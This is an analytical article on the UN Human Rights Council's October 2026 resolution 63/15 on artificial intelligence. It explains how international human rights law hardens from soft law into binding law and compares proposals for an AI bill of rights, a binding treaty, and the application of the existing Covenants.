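# Could the Human Rights Council's 2026 resolution on AI lead to binding global law?

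## What makes international human rights law binding

International human rights law is the body of rules on how governments must treat the people under their authority. It covers subjects from torture and fair trials to schooling and health care, and most of its written rules date from after the Second World War. There is no world parliament to pass these rules, so states make the rules that bind them, either by agreeing to them in writing or by behaving over time as if a rule were already law.

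On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states that debates human rights and makes recommendations, adopted resolution 63/15 on artificial intelligence. Later that month, in *Towards a global AI human rights law*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the lawyer Yuval Shany described it as the first detailed Council text devoted solely to AI. The resolution binds no state, but it is fair to ask whether it could lead to binding law, since some of today's binding human rights law began as non-binding text.

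### The Council and its powers

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, set up the Council in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights, which had lost credibility because some of its members had poor rights records. The Assembly approved the change by 170 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release from the time. The United States voted against it, objecting that the text did too little to keep the worst abusers out. The Council soon drew the same criticism as the Commission, as the Associated Press noted in *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026).

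The UN General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006 through resolution 60/251, *Human Rights Council*. Africa and Asia have 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, the mainly Western group seven and Eastern Europe six. The Assembly elects Council members by secret ballot, and a candidate needs a majority of all the Assembly's members, currently 97 votes. Members serve three-year terms, for at most two consecutive terms. The Assembly can suspend a member that commits gross and systematic human rights violations if two thirds of those present and voting agree.

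Council seats are contested less often than the election procedure suggests. On 13 October 2026, a week after the AI resolution, the Assembly filled 15 seats from exactly 15 candidates. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organisation that supports rights defenders, counted six elections since 2007, including this one, with no competition in any region, in *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Six of the 15 winners were sitting members, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026), so nine new members join on 1 January 2027, and any follow-up to the AI resolution after that date will come before a somewhat different Council. The United States is not a member. President Trump announced its withdrawal soon after his second term began. None of this changes the legal force of the Council's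 resolutions, but it may well affect how seriously other governments take them.

Under resolution 60/251, the Council hosts debates, reviews every state's human rights record in turn, responds to emergencies and offers technical help to countries that consent to it. It also took over the old Commission's system of independent experts. Some of its decisions have immediate practical effect inside the UN, such as those appointing investigators or sending fact-finding missions to places like Sudan and Ukraine. But it can only make recommendations to states. It may recommend steps to address violations and suggest to the General Assembly how international human rights law should develop.

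That last power is the most relevant to AI. The Council can propose developing the law, but the proposal then goes to the General Assembly, which cannot legislate either. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) observes that many Assembly declarations read like law although the Assembly has "no formal legislative power". The Council is a subsidiary organ of the Assembly, so it can hardly have more. The UN Security Council, by contrast, can impose obligations, as it did when it required Iraq to accept weapons inspections and pay compensation. The Assembly is also divided over the Council's work. In December 2025 it adopted *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2025), its resolution on the Council's annual report, by 114 votes to 7, with 59 abstentions.

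In 2026, several governments wanted to raise the Council's rank, and Uruguay and the European Union argued that it should become a principal organ of the UN, like the General Assembly. On 6 July the Assembly left the Council's status unchanged and decided to review it again between the Assembly's 90th and 95th sessions. ISHR's *States miss opportunity to strengthen Human Rights Council at its 20th Anniversary* (2026) puts those sessions between 2036 and 2041. ISHR thought a higher status could have given the Council's resolutions more political weight. It would not by itself have made them law, since the Assembly is a principal organ and its declarations do not bind states. ISHR also wants states to let the Council ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for advisory opinions on legal questions within the Council's mandate.

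The Council adopted the AI resolution without a vote, which is some evidence that its members agreed, but rather weak evidence that they agreed on any particular line. It means that no member asked for a vote, and this is how the Council usually works. At its session of June and July 2026 it adopted 25 of 28 texts by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Governments can let a text pass while dissociating themselves from all or part of it. In 2023, SpaceDaily reported, China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus on an earlier Council resolution on digital technologies without demanding a vote. In the July 2026 debate on the Council's rank, Russia's delegate supported adoption by consensus and then dissociated Russia from two paragraphs of the preamble, according to the transcript of that meeting,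 the United Nations' *General Assembly*.

### Treaties, custom and soft law

Binding rules between states come mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that states intend international law to govern, whether they call it a convention, a covenant or a protocol. Under the principle of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), a state must perform its treaties in good faith, even where they conflict with its domestic law, and may not abandon them because its preferences have changed.

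Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required, and it can bind a state that never signed anything on the subject. Courts look for both the practice and the belief that it is required, so a habit that states follow out of politeness or convenience does not count.

Soft law is the name for written standards that states or international bodies adopt without making them legally binding. Council resolutions belong here, and so do most Assembly declarations and the guidelines that governments issue to multinational companies. What a state loses with a soft text is the legal claim. If one state breaks a treaty and injures another, the injured state can demand reparation, use any dispute procedure that both have accepted and, within limits, retaliate. If a state ignores a soft standard, the others can protest and apply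 political pressure, and that is all. (In human rights the injured are mostly the state's own people, so other governments seldom have much reason to sue. This is one reason why committees of experts matter so much in this field.)

Abbott and colleagues left open how much calling a rule legally binding changes what governments do, at least when no court can apply the rule. They offered indirect evidence that it makes a difference. States take great care over whether a text is binding, which suggests that they believe it matters.

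Soft law can also harden, meaning that a non-binding standard becomes binding through a treaty, custom, interpretation or national law. According to *The Concept of Legalization*, a declaration may gradually shape what states do and expect of one another, until custom or a firmer agreement grows out of it. A government that has endorsed the soft text finds it harder to object to what comes next. The paper warns, however, that supporters of a declaration often claim immediate legal effect for it, as "instant custom" or as a summary of existing law, and that other lawyers hotly dispute such claims.

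### Voting, signing and ratifying

A vote for a Council resolution creates no treaty obligation, and a vote for a treaty's text does not create one by itself either. The vote on the text is part of adoption, which the South African foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as the act by which the negotiating states settle a treaty's form and content. After adoption, every state is still free not to join the treaty.

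States then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that signs has not yet consented to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and it obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) explains that for a treaty among many states, this typically means depositing a document with a central office such as the United Nations. States can agree that signature alone will bind them, but in modern practice they often require ratification as a separate step. A state that did not sign the treaty can accede to it instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

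Even after states ratify a treaty, it may not be in force, because most treaties need a minimum number of parties. The UN General Assembly adopted the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* on 16 December 1966. Under article 49, it took effect three months after the 35th state had ratified or acceded to it, on 23 March 1976, more than nine years later. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was still not in force in April 2026, although 178 states had ratified it, because it requires ratification by a list of named states and some of them have not ratified.

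### The two Covenants

The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 3 January 1976, accompanies the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights. Together they are known as the two Covenants. The civil and political Covenant covers privacy, free expression and fair trial, while the economic and social Covenant covers work, health and education. The economic and social Covenant is also weaker, because a state undertakes "to take steps" towards realising the rights "progressively", which gives poor or reluctant states considerable latitude. A committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, monitors each Covenant.

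The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and 173 to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights as of 30 April 2026. At least 18 of the 193 UN members are therefore not parties to the first Covenant and at least 20 are not parties to the second. The numbers could be higher because the totals may include parties that are not UN members.

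Both Covenants apply whatever technology a state uses. Police searching a crowd for a suspect must respect the right to privacy whether an officer or an algorithm matches the faces. Most governments therefore already have binding human rights duties when they use AI, and the Council reaffirmed in resolution 63/15 that international law applies to the technology. It is still unclear whether states will add obligations specific to AI, such as a duty to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it, or to tell people how it reached a decision about them.

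### Three measures of hardness

"Binding" sounds like a yes-or-no matter, and for a lawyer asking whether a state has broken the law it largely is. For following a standard as it hardens, a finer instrument helps. Abbott and colleagues proposed three measures:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. At the low end are texts whose drafters expressly denied any intention to create law.
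- **Precision** is how clearly the rule fixes what a state must do in given circumstances. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, and "do not drive recklessly" is not.
- **Delegation** is how far states have given outside bodies, such as courts or expert committees, the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The definition deliberately leaves out whether states comply and how demanding the rule is, so a soft-law standard can be stricter than one in a treaty.

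An agreement's scores for obligation, precision and delegation can differ widely. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which began the international effort to protect the ozone layer, scored high on obligation and low on the other two. It was fully binding, but most of its commitments were so general that they amounted to encouragement, and it gave no independent body authority over them. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed, binding rules on ozone-depleting substances. This greatly increased precision, while delegation stayed low. By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but deliberately non-binding.

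On AI, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights looks more like the Vienna Convention. Its obligations are binding, but its drafters in 1966 could not have specified how the right to privacy applies to face-recognition systems. The law could harden in more than one way. States could negotiate an AI treaty, which would create new obligations. Or a treaty body could specify what an existing right requires of governments that use AI, which would make the law more precise without a new ratification.

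Precise wording matters more in international law than in domestic law. A national legislature can write "due care" into a statute and leave the courts to work out what it means. Internationally there is often no such court, so governments mostly interpret for themselves the vague rules meant to govern their conduct. If no outside body can judge what counts as "appropriate safeguards" on AI, each government decides whether its own safeguards are appropriate.

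Abbott and Snidal (2000) argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments and other actors often prefer softer arrangements for their advantages, so a soft text is not necessarily a failed attempt at a hard one. Soft texts also do not always harden over time. The ozone rules hardened within two years, but the legal strength of the whaling regime stayed about the same even as its content changed, and the rules on exchange rates grew weaker when governments moved from fixed to floating rates.

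## What resolution 63/15 says and sets in motion

The Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, on the implications of AI for the promotion and protection of human rights, without a vote on 6 October 2026. Its autumn session ran from 7 September to 7 October and produced 37 resolutions, nine of them on serious violations in particular countries, according to *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), written for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers. Governments did vote on some of the country resolutions, including those that renewed monitoring of Russia, Sudan and Venezuela.

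### Sponsors and adoption

Bangladesh led the core group, the eight states that wrote the resolution and steered it through negotiations. The other members were Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. This list comes from a press release by Bangladesh's mission in Geneva, reported in Bengali by bdnews24.com (2026). The mission presented the draft at a pre-session meeting in August and later called its adoption an important milestone.

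Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored the text, as Shany noted for the Institute for Ethics in AI. The core group's eight members already come from four regions (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the mainly Western group), so if all eight co-sponsored it, no Eastern European state did. Velez credits Bangladesh and other states of the Global South, which is broadly right but overlooks Austria and Greece.

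Switzerland did not lead this resolution, although a quick reading of its government's notice of 7 October could suggest that it did. The notice, reproduced in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026), opens with the Council's work on AI and goes straight on to two resolutions that Switzerland did lead, both on transitional justice, or how societies deal with past atrocities.

It is harder to establish whether any government had reservations. The Swiss news agency ATS reported that the Council approved the text by consensus, and its story, which the regional broadcaster La Télé carried as *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), named no state that distanced itself. But a short news story can easily leave out a dissociation like the one by China and India in 2023.

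Governments were more divided in the General Assembly. On 25 November, one of its committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft in a dispute over the UN's role in discussions of AI. Governments can evidently accept a general text on AI and human rights while disagreeing about who should make the rules.

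### The preamble

A UN resolution has two parts. In the preamble, states recall earlier texts and set out their concerns. In the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, they decide or recommend something. Resolution 63/15 has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. Ideas that appear only in the preamble give reasons and context for the recommendations but are not recommendations themselves.

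The preamble opens with the texts and institutions on which the Council wants to build. By Shany's account they include:

- the two Covenants
- the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for governments and companies
- the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed in 2024
- recommendations from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture
- the preliminary report of a new UN scientific panel on AI
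- the Council's own past resolutions.

Only the two Covenants on this list are treaties. The rest is soft law, or simply expert advice.

The Council then surveys how AI could affect people's rights. It mentions benefits for health, education, research, access to information and development. Its longer list of dangers covers discrimination (including profiling), privacy, freedom of opinion and expression, participation in public affairs, violence and labour standards. The Council also notes effects on the environment, gaps between and within countries, risks to children and victims of racism, and the position of languages with little digital material.

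The preamble then says that human dignity and human agency should "remain central" to AI, and that states should promote transparency, accountability, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies. The Council also calls for impact assessments and human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm one's activities do to human rights. These are among the most practical ideas in the resolution, since a legislator could turn either into a checklist for companies. It is a little disappointing that Shany's summary places them in the preamble.

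Much of the remaining preamble is about development. The Council wants poorer countries to have training, shared knowledge, technology transfer and access to open models, so that they can take a "full, equal and meaningful" part in discussions of AI. Velez singled out this concern, especially the worry that a few actors will hold most of the technical capacity. bdnews24.com quoted the Bangladeshi mission on AI's promise for development and innovation. The attention to development probably made consensus easier, because a government unenthusiastic about new privacy rules could still find something it wanted in the text.

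### What the operative paragraphs ask

UN drafters choose the opening verb of each operative paragraph with some care. They use "reaffirms" to restate what states have already accepted, "calls upon" to make a recommendation, and "encourages" to make a gentler one. Paragraphs that open with "requests" usually address a UN official or body, and are the most likely to produce a result because the recipient works for the UN.

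The Council begins by reaffirming that AI can both help and harm human rights, and that international law applies to its design, development, deployment, use and governance. Shany suggests that this may include the law of armed conflict and the principles of the UN Charter as well as human rights law. This paragraph of the resolution comes closest to binding law, but it adds no duty, since the Covenants already bind their parties. It is mainly useful because a government that accepted it will find it awkward to argue later that AI is too new for existing treaties to cover.

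The Council then calls on states to consider human rights when they develop their own rules on AI, and to take appropriate measures against the harm. La Télé adds that states should combat discrimination and establish who is responsible. When governments regulate AI, they should also help other countries participate and ensure access to information about AI systems.

They should also take account of different national contexts and capacities. That is sensible, since Nepal cannot staff the kind of regulator that Germany can, but it also gives every government an excuse to do less. The word "progressively" has the same effect in the economic and social Covenant. Under the Covenant, however, a treaty body can question a state about its progress, and resolution 63/15 has no equivalent.

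Other recommendations are that states should work together more closely and make their AI initiatives more coherent. They should also work with the UN and others to support digital public goods, which are openly available resources such as software and data, and in particular wider access to digital infrastructure.

The resolution covers companies mainly through the Guiding Principles and the passage on due diligence. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights and check their operations for harm, but the principles are not legally binding. Ignoring resolution 63/15 would therefore not in itself be illegal for an AI developer, though the developer might well break a national law on the same subject.

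### Does the resolution ban anything?

The Swiss agency's story makes the text sound much stricter. According to La Télé, any application that does not respect human rights must be banned, and a human must control every decision involving AI. If the Council had written that, it would have gone further than most national laws.

Shany describes the passage on international law in much milder terms, as a reaffirmation that the law applies, followed by a call for appropriate measures. The agency's version is defensible only in the sense that a government that is party to the Covenant on civil and political rights already acts unlawfully if it uses an AI system in a way that violates the Covenant. But that prohibition comes from the treaty. The Council can only make recommendations, so its resolution could not have imposed a ban even if it had used the word.

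The reporter may have been condensing language like that in the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. The United States led that resolution, more than 120 other states backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, UN News). The Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

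The 2024 wording is firmer than a call for appropriate measures, since it tells governments to stop using certain systems, but it is less firm than it looks. A state that runs a system which cannot comply with human rights law is presumably breaking that law already, so on this point the Assembly was asking states to meet obligations they already had. The reference to undue risks goes further, though each government may judge for itself which risks are undue.

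In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 urged states, especially when negotiating the Global Digital Compact, to read the 2024 resolution together with UN work that deals more closely with rights, such as the recommendations of the UN's independent experts on AI.

On human control, Shany quotes the phrase "meaningful human oversight", one item in the preamble's list of things to promote. Overseeing a system is different from controlling every decision it makes. A city that uses software to assess benefit claims could say that it oversees the system if staff audit a sample of decisions each month. If a person had to control every decision, someone would have to look at each claim, which would remove much of the reason for buying the software.

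Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had wanted something more definite. On the session's opening day he called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and set up independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). He directed the call at countries that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains, and said he would write to the companies himself. The safeguards that Shany quotes from the preamble do not include independent verification.

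### A discussion and a report

The resolution requires the Council to hold a discussion on AI in June 2027 and the High Commissioner's office to deliver a report about a year after the adoption, according to La Télé. The order is slightly awkward because the discussion comes some months before the report is due, but the office can use what governments say in June. Geneva is also due to host the next global AI summit that month, with regulation on the agenda, which could draw attention either to the Council's discussion or away from it.

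Neither step creates a body to monitor what governments do with AI or gives anyone a drafting mandate, which is a UN decision instructing a group of states to negotiate the text of a treaty. The Swiss report on the follow-up mentions neither a monitoring body nor a mandate, and treaty negotiations would have been much bigger news than a discussion.

The Council does set up monitors when enough of its members want them. At the same session, Velez recounts, it renewed investigative or monitoring mandates on several countries, some of them by vote. The core group on AI had little chance of winning consensus for anything so intrusive, and it may not have wanted to try. A text that passes without opposition and leads to a report gives its sponsors a reason to return to the subject.

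Even the report depends on funding. At its June and July 2025 session, the Council invited the High Commissioner's office to assess which activities ordered by the Council were still feasible during the UN's financial crisis, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025). ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a collection of civil society reactions to the autumn session, reports that a year later the crisis had cut reporting and resources for about one in four of the Council's independent experts on particular themes. A late or thin report on AI would not be very surprising.

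### The earlier resolutions

The Council has adopted resolutions on digital technology and human rights every two years since 2019. These have mostly led to studies and further resolutions. In 2019 it asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the impact of new digital technologies. In 2021 it took note of the finished study in resolution 47/23. The next resolution in the series, 53/29 of 2023, cites two further UN reports in its preamble.

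The 2021 resolution already contains much of the wording used in 2026. Its preamble stresses "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" in the use of new technologies. It also mentions impact assessments and supports meaningful participation by companies, academics and civil society. Five years later, the Council was promoting appropriate safeguards and *meaningful* human oversight. Adding "meaningful" is an improvement because it rules out an official who approves whatever the machine suggests, but the wording still doesn't specify how many people a government should employ or what power they need to overrule a system.

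In 2023 the core group, then made up of Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea, chose to focus on AI itself, according to Global Partners Digital (2023), an organisation that followed the negotiations and submitted comments. The organisation thought the discussion had moved from diagnosing problems to substance. The Council called for transparency about AI's risks and responsible use of the data that AI systems collect, according to *UN turns spotlight on risks posed by AI* (2023), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK. In the preamble of resolution 53/29, the Council also recognised that digital divides can amplify existing inequalities and that the risks of new technologies can fall disproportionately on women and girls.

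In July 2025 the Council adopted resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote, according to the UN's record. The resolution again covers digital technologies in general. A draft from the same series, with the same title, affirms that the same rights apply online as offline. Resolution 63/15 reaffirms a closely related principle, that international law applies to AI.

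Resolution 63/15 is new in dealing only with AI, but its requests are less new. The change of leadership may matter more than the change of wording. Austria is the only state in both the 2023 and 2026 core groups, and the lead has passed to Bangladesh, which mainly buys AI systems. If Bangladesh and its partners present further versions of their resolution regularly, the Council will have two series of resolutions that cover AI. The two series could reinforce each other, or governments could pick whichever wording suits them.

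### What civil society wanted

The organisations whose reactions ISHR published welcomed the resolution's attention to economic, social and cultural rights and its recognition that AI can harm the environment, although they want the core group to address environmental damage in more depth in future. They also noted with approval that the Council acknowledged the uneven spread of AI and the concentration of the wealth it creates.

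They regretted that the text does too little on AI-enabled surveillance and on the freedoms of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to historically marginalised groups. The complaint about assembly looks well founded. Shany's list of the rights that the Council considers at risk includes privacy, expression and participation in public affairs, but not assembly or association. Yet some people will stay away from demonstrations if the police can identify everyone there from video.

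The critics' case is less clear-cut on marginalised groups, because the preamble does mention people in vulnerable situations, particularly children and victims of racism. The critics want stronger wording that recognises that AI can make existing discrimination worse, rather than only noting that these groups may suffer negative effects. On the same day, the Council adopted a separate resolution on women and girls, in which it urged states to prevent gender-based violence facilitated by digital tools, according to La Télé.

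According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*, the Council condemned unlawful surveillance in a separate July 2026 resolution on freedom of expression, which also paid considerable attention to AI. A lawyer trying to show that the Council objects to governments spying on journalists can cite that text. But courts, committees and ministries looking for the Council's position on AI will turn first to resolution 63/15, where they will find less than the critics hoped. Shany also thinks that 63/15 falls short in several ways.

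### How hard is it?

On Abbott and colleagues' measures of obligation, precision and delegation, resolution 63/15 scores low throughout.

The resolution creates almost no legal obligation and uses non-binding verbs such as "calls upon". Its paragraph on international law refers to binding rules, but those rules would be equally strong without the resolution.

Resolution 63/15 has low precision, though not uniformly. It lists subjects for governments to consider, from discrimination to remedies, and the list is long enough to be useful to an official drafting a law. But it does not specify how serious a risk must be before an impact assessment is necessary, who must be able to overrule the system, or how quickly a person who complains must get an answer. The Helsinki Final Act did not bind states either, but Abbott and colleagues rated its precision as high, and resolution 63/15 falls well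 short of that. The resolution's most exact provisions cover the June discussion and the report, which concern the UN's own calendar.

Delegation is also minimal. The High Commissioner's office may collect information and offer its views, but writing a report gives it no authority to decide whether a government has respected anyone's rights. Still, the report is the most likely source of change before 2028. If the office specified what meaningful human oversight requires of a welfare agency, for example, the standard would become more precise, though no state would have agreed to be bound by it. A treaty body could then use that definition when it next interprets one of the Covenants.

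## Whether AI needs new human rights law

In an October 2026 post for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Yuval Shany called resolution 63/15 "a welcome development" that "falls short in several ways". He took it as a sign that states are increasingly interested in specifying human rights standards for AI. Human rights lawyers disagree about whether there should be a global AI human rights law. Some want a list of rights written specially for AI. Others think the rights in the two Covenants already cover the technology, and that the main task is to spell out what those rights require and make governments comply.

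The disagreement affects how the law could harden, because only new rights would need states to agree on a new text.

### The case for an AI bill of rights

Shany made a fuller argument a year earlier in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), a white paper that draws on four consultations with research centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Much of his complaint about existing law is that it is too general. A human rights treaty typically has ten to thirty substantive provisions, each of which outlines what one right covers, what the state owes and when the state may restrict that right.

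Recent texts on AI mostly miss this middle level. The Global Digital Compact refers to human rights in very general terms. The European Union's AI Act has long technical rules on, for example, live facial recognition, but often doesn't make clear which human right is at stake. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation comes closer, since it gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machine. But it applies only where a case has some connection with the EU, and a person can lose its protection by clicking "I agree".

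Shany proposes seven rights. For each, existing law already does part of the job:

| Proposed right | Existing rights that help | What the new right would add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Health, education, the benefits of scientific progress | Standards of affordability, safety and reliability |
| Protection of privacy from harmful uses of AI | Privacy | Privacy built into the design, less reliance on consent, a ban on the most intrusive surveillance |
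| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Non-discrimination | Testing for unequal results, and protection for groups that the law does not traditionally recognise |
| Transparency and explanation | Reasoned court judgments, access to information, bans on arbitrary treatment | Notice that AI is in use, and intelligible reasons, from companies as well as governments |
| Freedom from manipulation by algorithms | Freedom of thought and opinion, privacy | Protection from subtler influence, such as designs that exploit a user's weaknesses |
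| A human decision and human-to-human interaction | Fair trial, freedom from degrading treatment | A way to refuse a machine's decision or challenge it before a person |
| Accountability for harm | An effective remedy | Rules on who answers for harm when many companies had a hand in the system |

Some of these proposals depart further from existing law than others. The right concerning bias largely explains how to apply the existing ban on discrimination, though it would also extend the ban somewhat. For example, a lending model might mark down people who apply late at night from old phones, and no treaty lists them as a protected group. The right to an explanation is a bigger step because human rights law has not generally required private companies to give reasons. It may also be impossible to satisfy. Shany accepts that engineers sometimes cannot give an explanation that is both intelligible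 and true to how the system works. In those cases, society has to choose between doing without the system and using it without an explanation.

Shany wants soft law for now. Participants in the consultations broadly agreed that states were unlikely to conclude a global treaty, and that any treaty they did conclude would be heavily diluted. Courts and committees could use a non-binding text to interpret existing treaties, and states could turn it into binding law when conditions improved. He also argues on principle that representative bodies should debate the rights before anyone makes them binding. Soft law also lets him postpone the awkward question of whether companies should have human rights obligations of their own.

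He nevertheless thinks the work is urgent. In a comment for the University of Oxford (2025), he argued that safeguards might be too expensive or impossible to add later, and that a bill of rights could make the duties of AI companies and regulators more certain.

Resolution 63/15 is not that bill, although its preamble, as Shany summarises it, touches on six of his seven subjects (all but manipulation). It mostly treats them as risks to note or aims to promote, and does not specify what any individual could claim.

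### Going straight to a treaty

Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) want faster action. Their white paper, *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, argues for a binding convention and presents a draft, the Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights. More than 50 experts contributed to the draft after a summit in Munich in July 2024. It would prohibit harmful uses of AI and set up enforcement mechanisms. The individual rights they want overlap with Shany's. People could opt out of AI systems, have their data forgotten, ask for explanations and obtain remedies.

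They also think that a list of individual rights is too narrow. They want the law to cover the whole supply chain for AI and data, and to protect collective rights, including those of indigenous peoples. This is a fair criticism of a purely individual approach. If a system treats everyone in a region slightly worse, it may not harm any one resident enough for them to bring a case, or even to notice.

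Kriebitz and Corrigan look to the Human Rights Council to start the process. As evidence that it can, they cite its endorsement of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011 and its recognition of a right to a healthy environment in 2021. Both were important, but they are soft law. They show that the Council can get governments to take up a subject, but not that it can get them to sign a treaty. Shany describes the efforts to follow the Guiding Principles with a binding instrument as futile so far.

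Still, a treaty could set up a body with authority to apply the rules. Shany's bill would describe the rights in detail but deliberately leave which institutions should enforce them to be decided later.

### Existing rights, properly applied

The High Commissioner's office took a different approach in a report published on 18 June 2026, nearly four months before the Council adopted resolution 63/15. The report, which the Council had requested in resolution 59/11, covers what states owe people throughout the life of an AI system, from design and purchase to daily use.

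Its central concept is human rights due diligence, which most people associate with companies. The office treats it as a duty of states as well, and an old one. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces the duty to cases such as the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and Corfu Channel, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. Under this duty, a state must act on dangers it knows or ought to know about. Researchers have documented biased algorithms and automated errors so thoroughly that a government can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised by them.

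In the office's view, AI makes the duty harder to carry out but does not reduce it. The systems are opaque, they use large amounts of personal data, and even a small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. They are also built by long chains of suppliers in several countries, so no single government oversees all of the work. For example, a ministry may buy a system from a company that rents computing from a second firm and hired a third to label the data abroad.

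The office's recommendations are fairly concrete. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, governments should:

- require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in real use
- keep public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use
- give people a right to contest AI-assisted decisions, with access to human review
- regulate private developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers
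- refrain from using a system where they cannot effectively reduce its risks, particularly in policing, border control, welfare and military operations.

The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* says the High Commissioner's office wants states to remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive trade secrecy claims.

This goes a long way towards filling the gap that Shany described in November 2025, when he wrote that nobody had produced a detailed and broadly supported roadmap for applying human rights to AI. Seven months later there was a detailed one from a UN office, but governments had not negotiated or approved its contents.

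In a 2026 resolution on disinformation, the Council reaffirmed that the rights people have offline also apply online and throughout the life of AI systems, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. But in May 2025, the Council's working group on business reported that existing ways of getting a remedy were "struggling to keep up" with the rapid and mostly unregulated spread of AI. The High Commissioner's report does little about this. García Salamanca notes that it proposes no binding mechanism for states that lack the will or the technical capacity to comply, and only recommends that they use the office's advisory services.

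It is also unclear how far interpretation can go, since neither Covenant mentions registers of algorithms or a right to contest an AI-assisted decision. The office derives both from older and broader duties, and a government could reply that it never agreed to them. Some experts Shany consulted preferred to build gradually on existing law in this way, through court rulings, academic work and rules for particular sectors. Shany fears that judges and experts who stretch old rights too far provoke a political backlash. They also produce "mega-rights", such as an ever-expanding right to privacy, that become hard to define or apply.

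But drafting new rights is also risky. A campaign for a new right to an explanation might suggest that people have no such right now, and a government could quote the campaigners against a claimant who relied on the Covenants. States might also use the negotiations to agree on weaker protections than the Covenants already require.

Both camps want more detail, so they are closer than their labels suggest. Lane compared international, regional and national initiatives in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* and found that many of them make the law more certain. She concluded that further clarification is "badly needed", especially on the responsibilities of companies developing AI.

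### Can there be too many rights?

An older objection is that new rights can devalue the ones people already have. In 1968 the lawyer Richard Bilder observed that, in practice, whatever the General Assembly calls a human right is one. In *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), Philip Alston agreed that the Assembly had this authority, but he warned that the authority was in serious danger of being undermined and proposed "quality control".

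Recognizing too many claims as human rights can weaken them all, a problem lawyers now call rights inflation. If the Assembly can make a claim a human right by declaring it one, its declarations carry weight only while it makes them sparingly. A government accused of both torturing prisoners and failing to provide affordable access to AI chatbots will find it easier to treat human rights as optional goals.

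The objection is much weaker against texts that elaborate an existing right. The Convention against Torture spelled out a prohibition already in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it would be hard to argue that the detail weakened the ban. Most of the rights on Shany's list also elaborate existing ones. His right of access to AI systems seems the most open to the objection, because it depends on what is reasonably available and what a state can afford.

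In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany describes a common pattern in how claims become human rights. Supporters make a moral case, show that the problem needs a new right, and point to broad political support. The summary of his seminar *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023) makes clear that he was describing how people have justified new rights in the past, and did not propose a standard that future ones must meet. The pattern could serve as a rough test, but only if it can be used to reject some claims.

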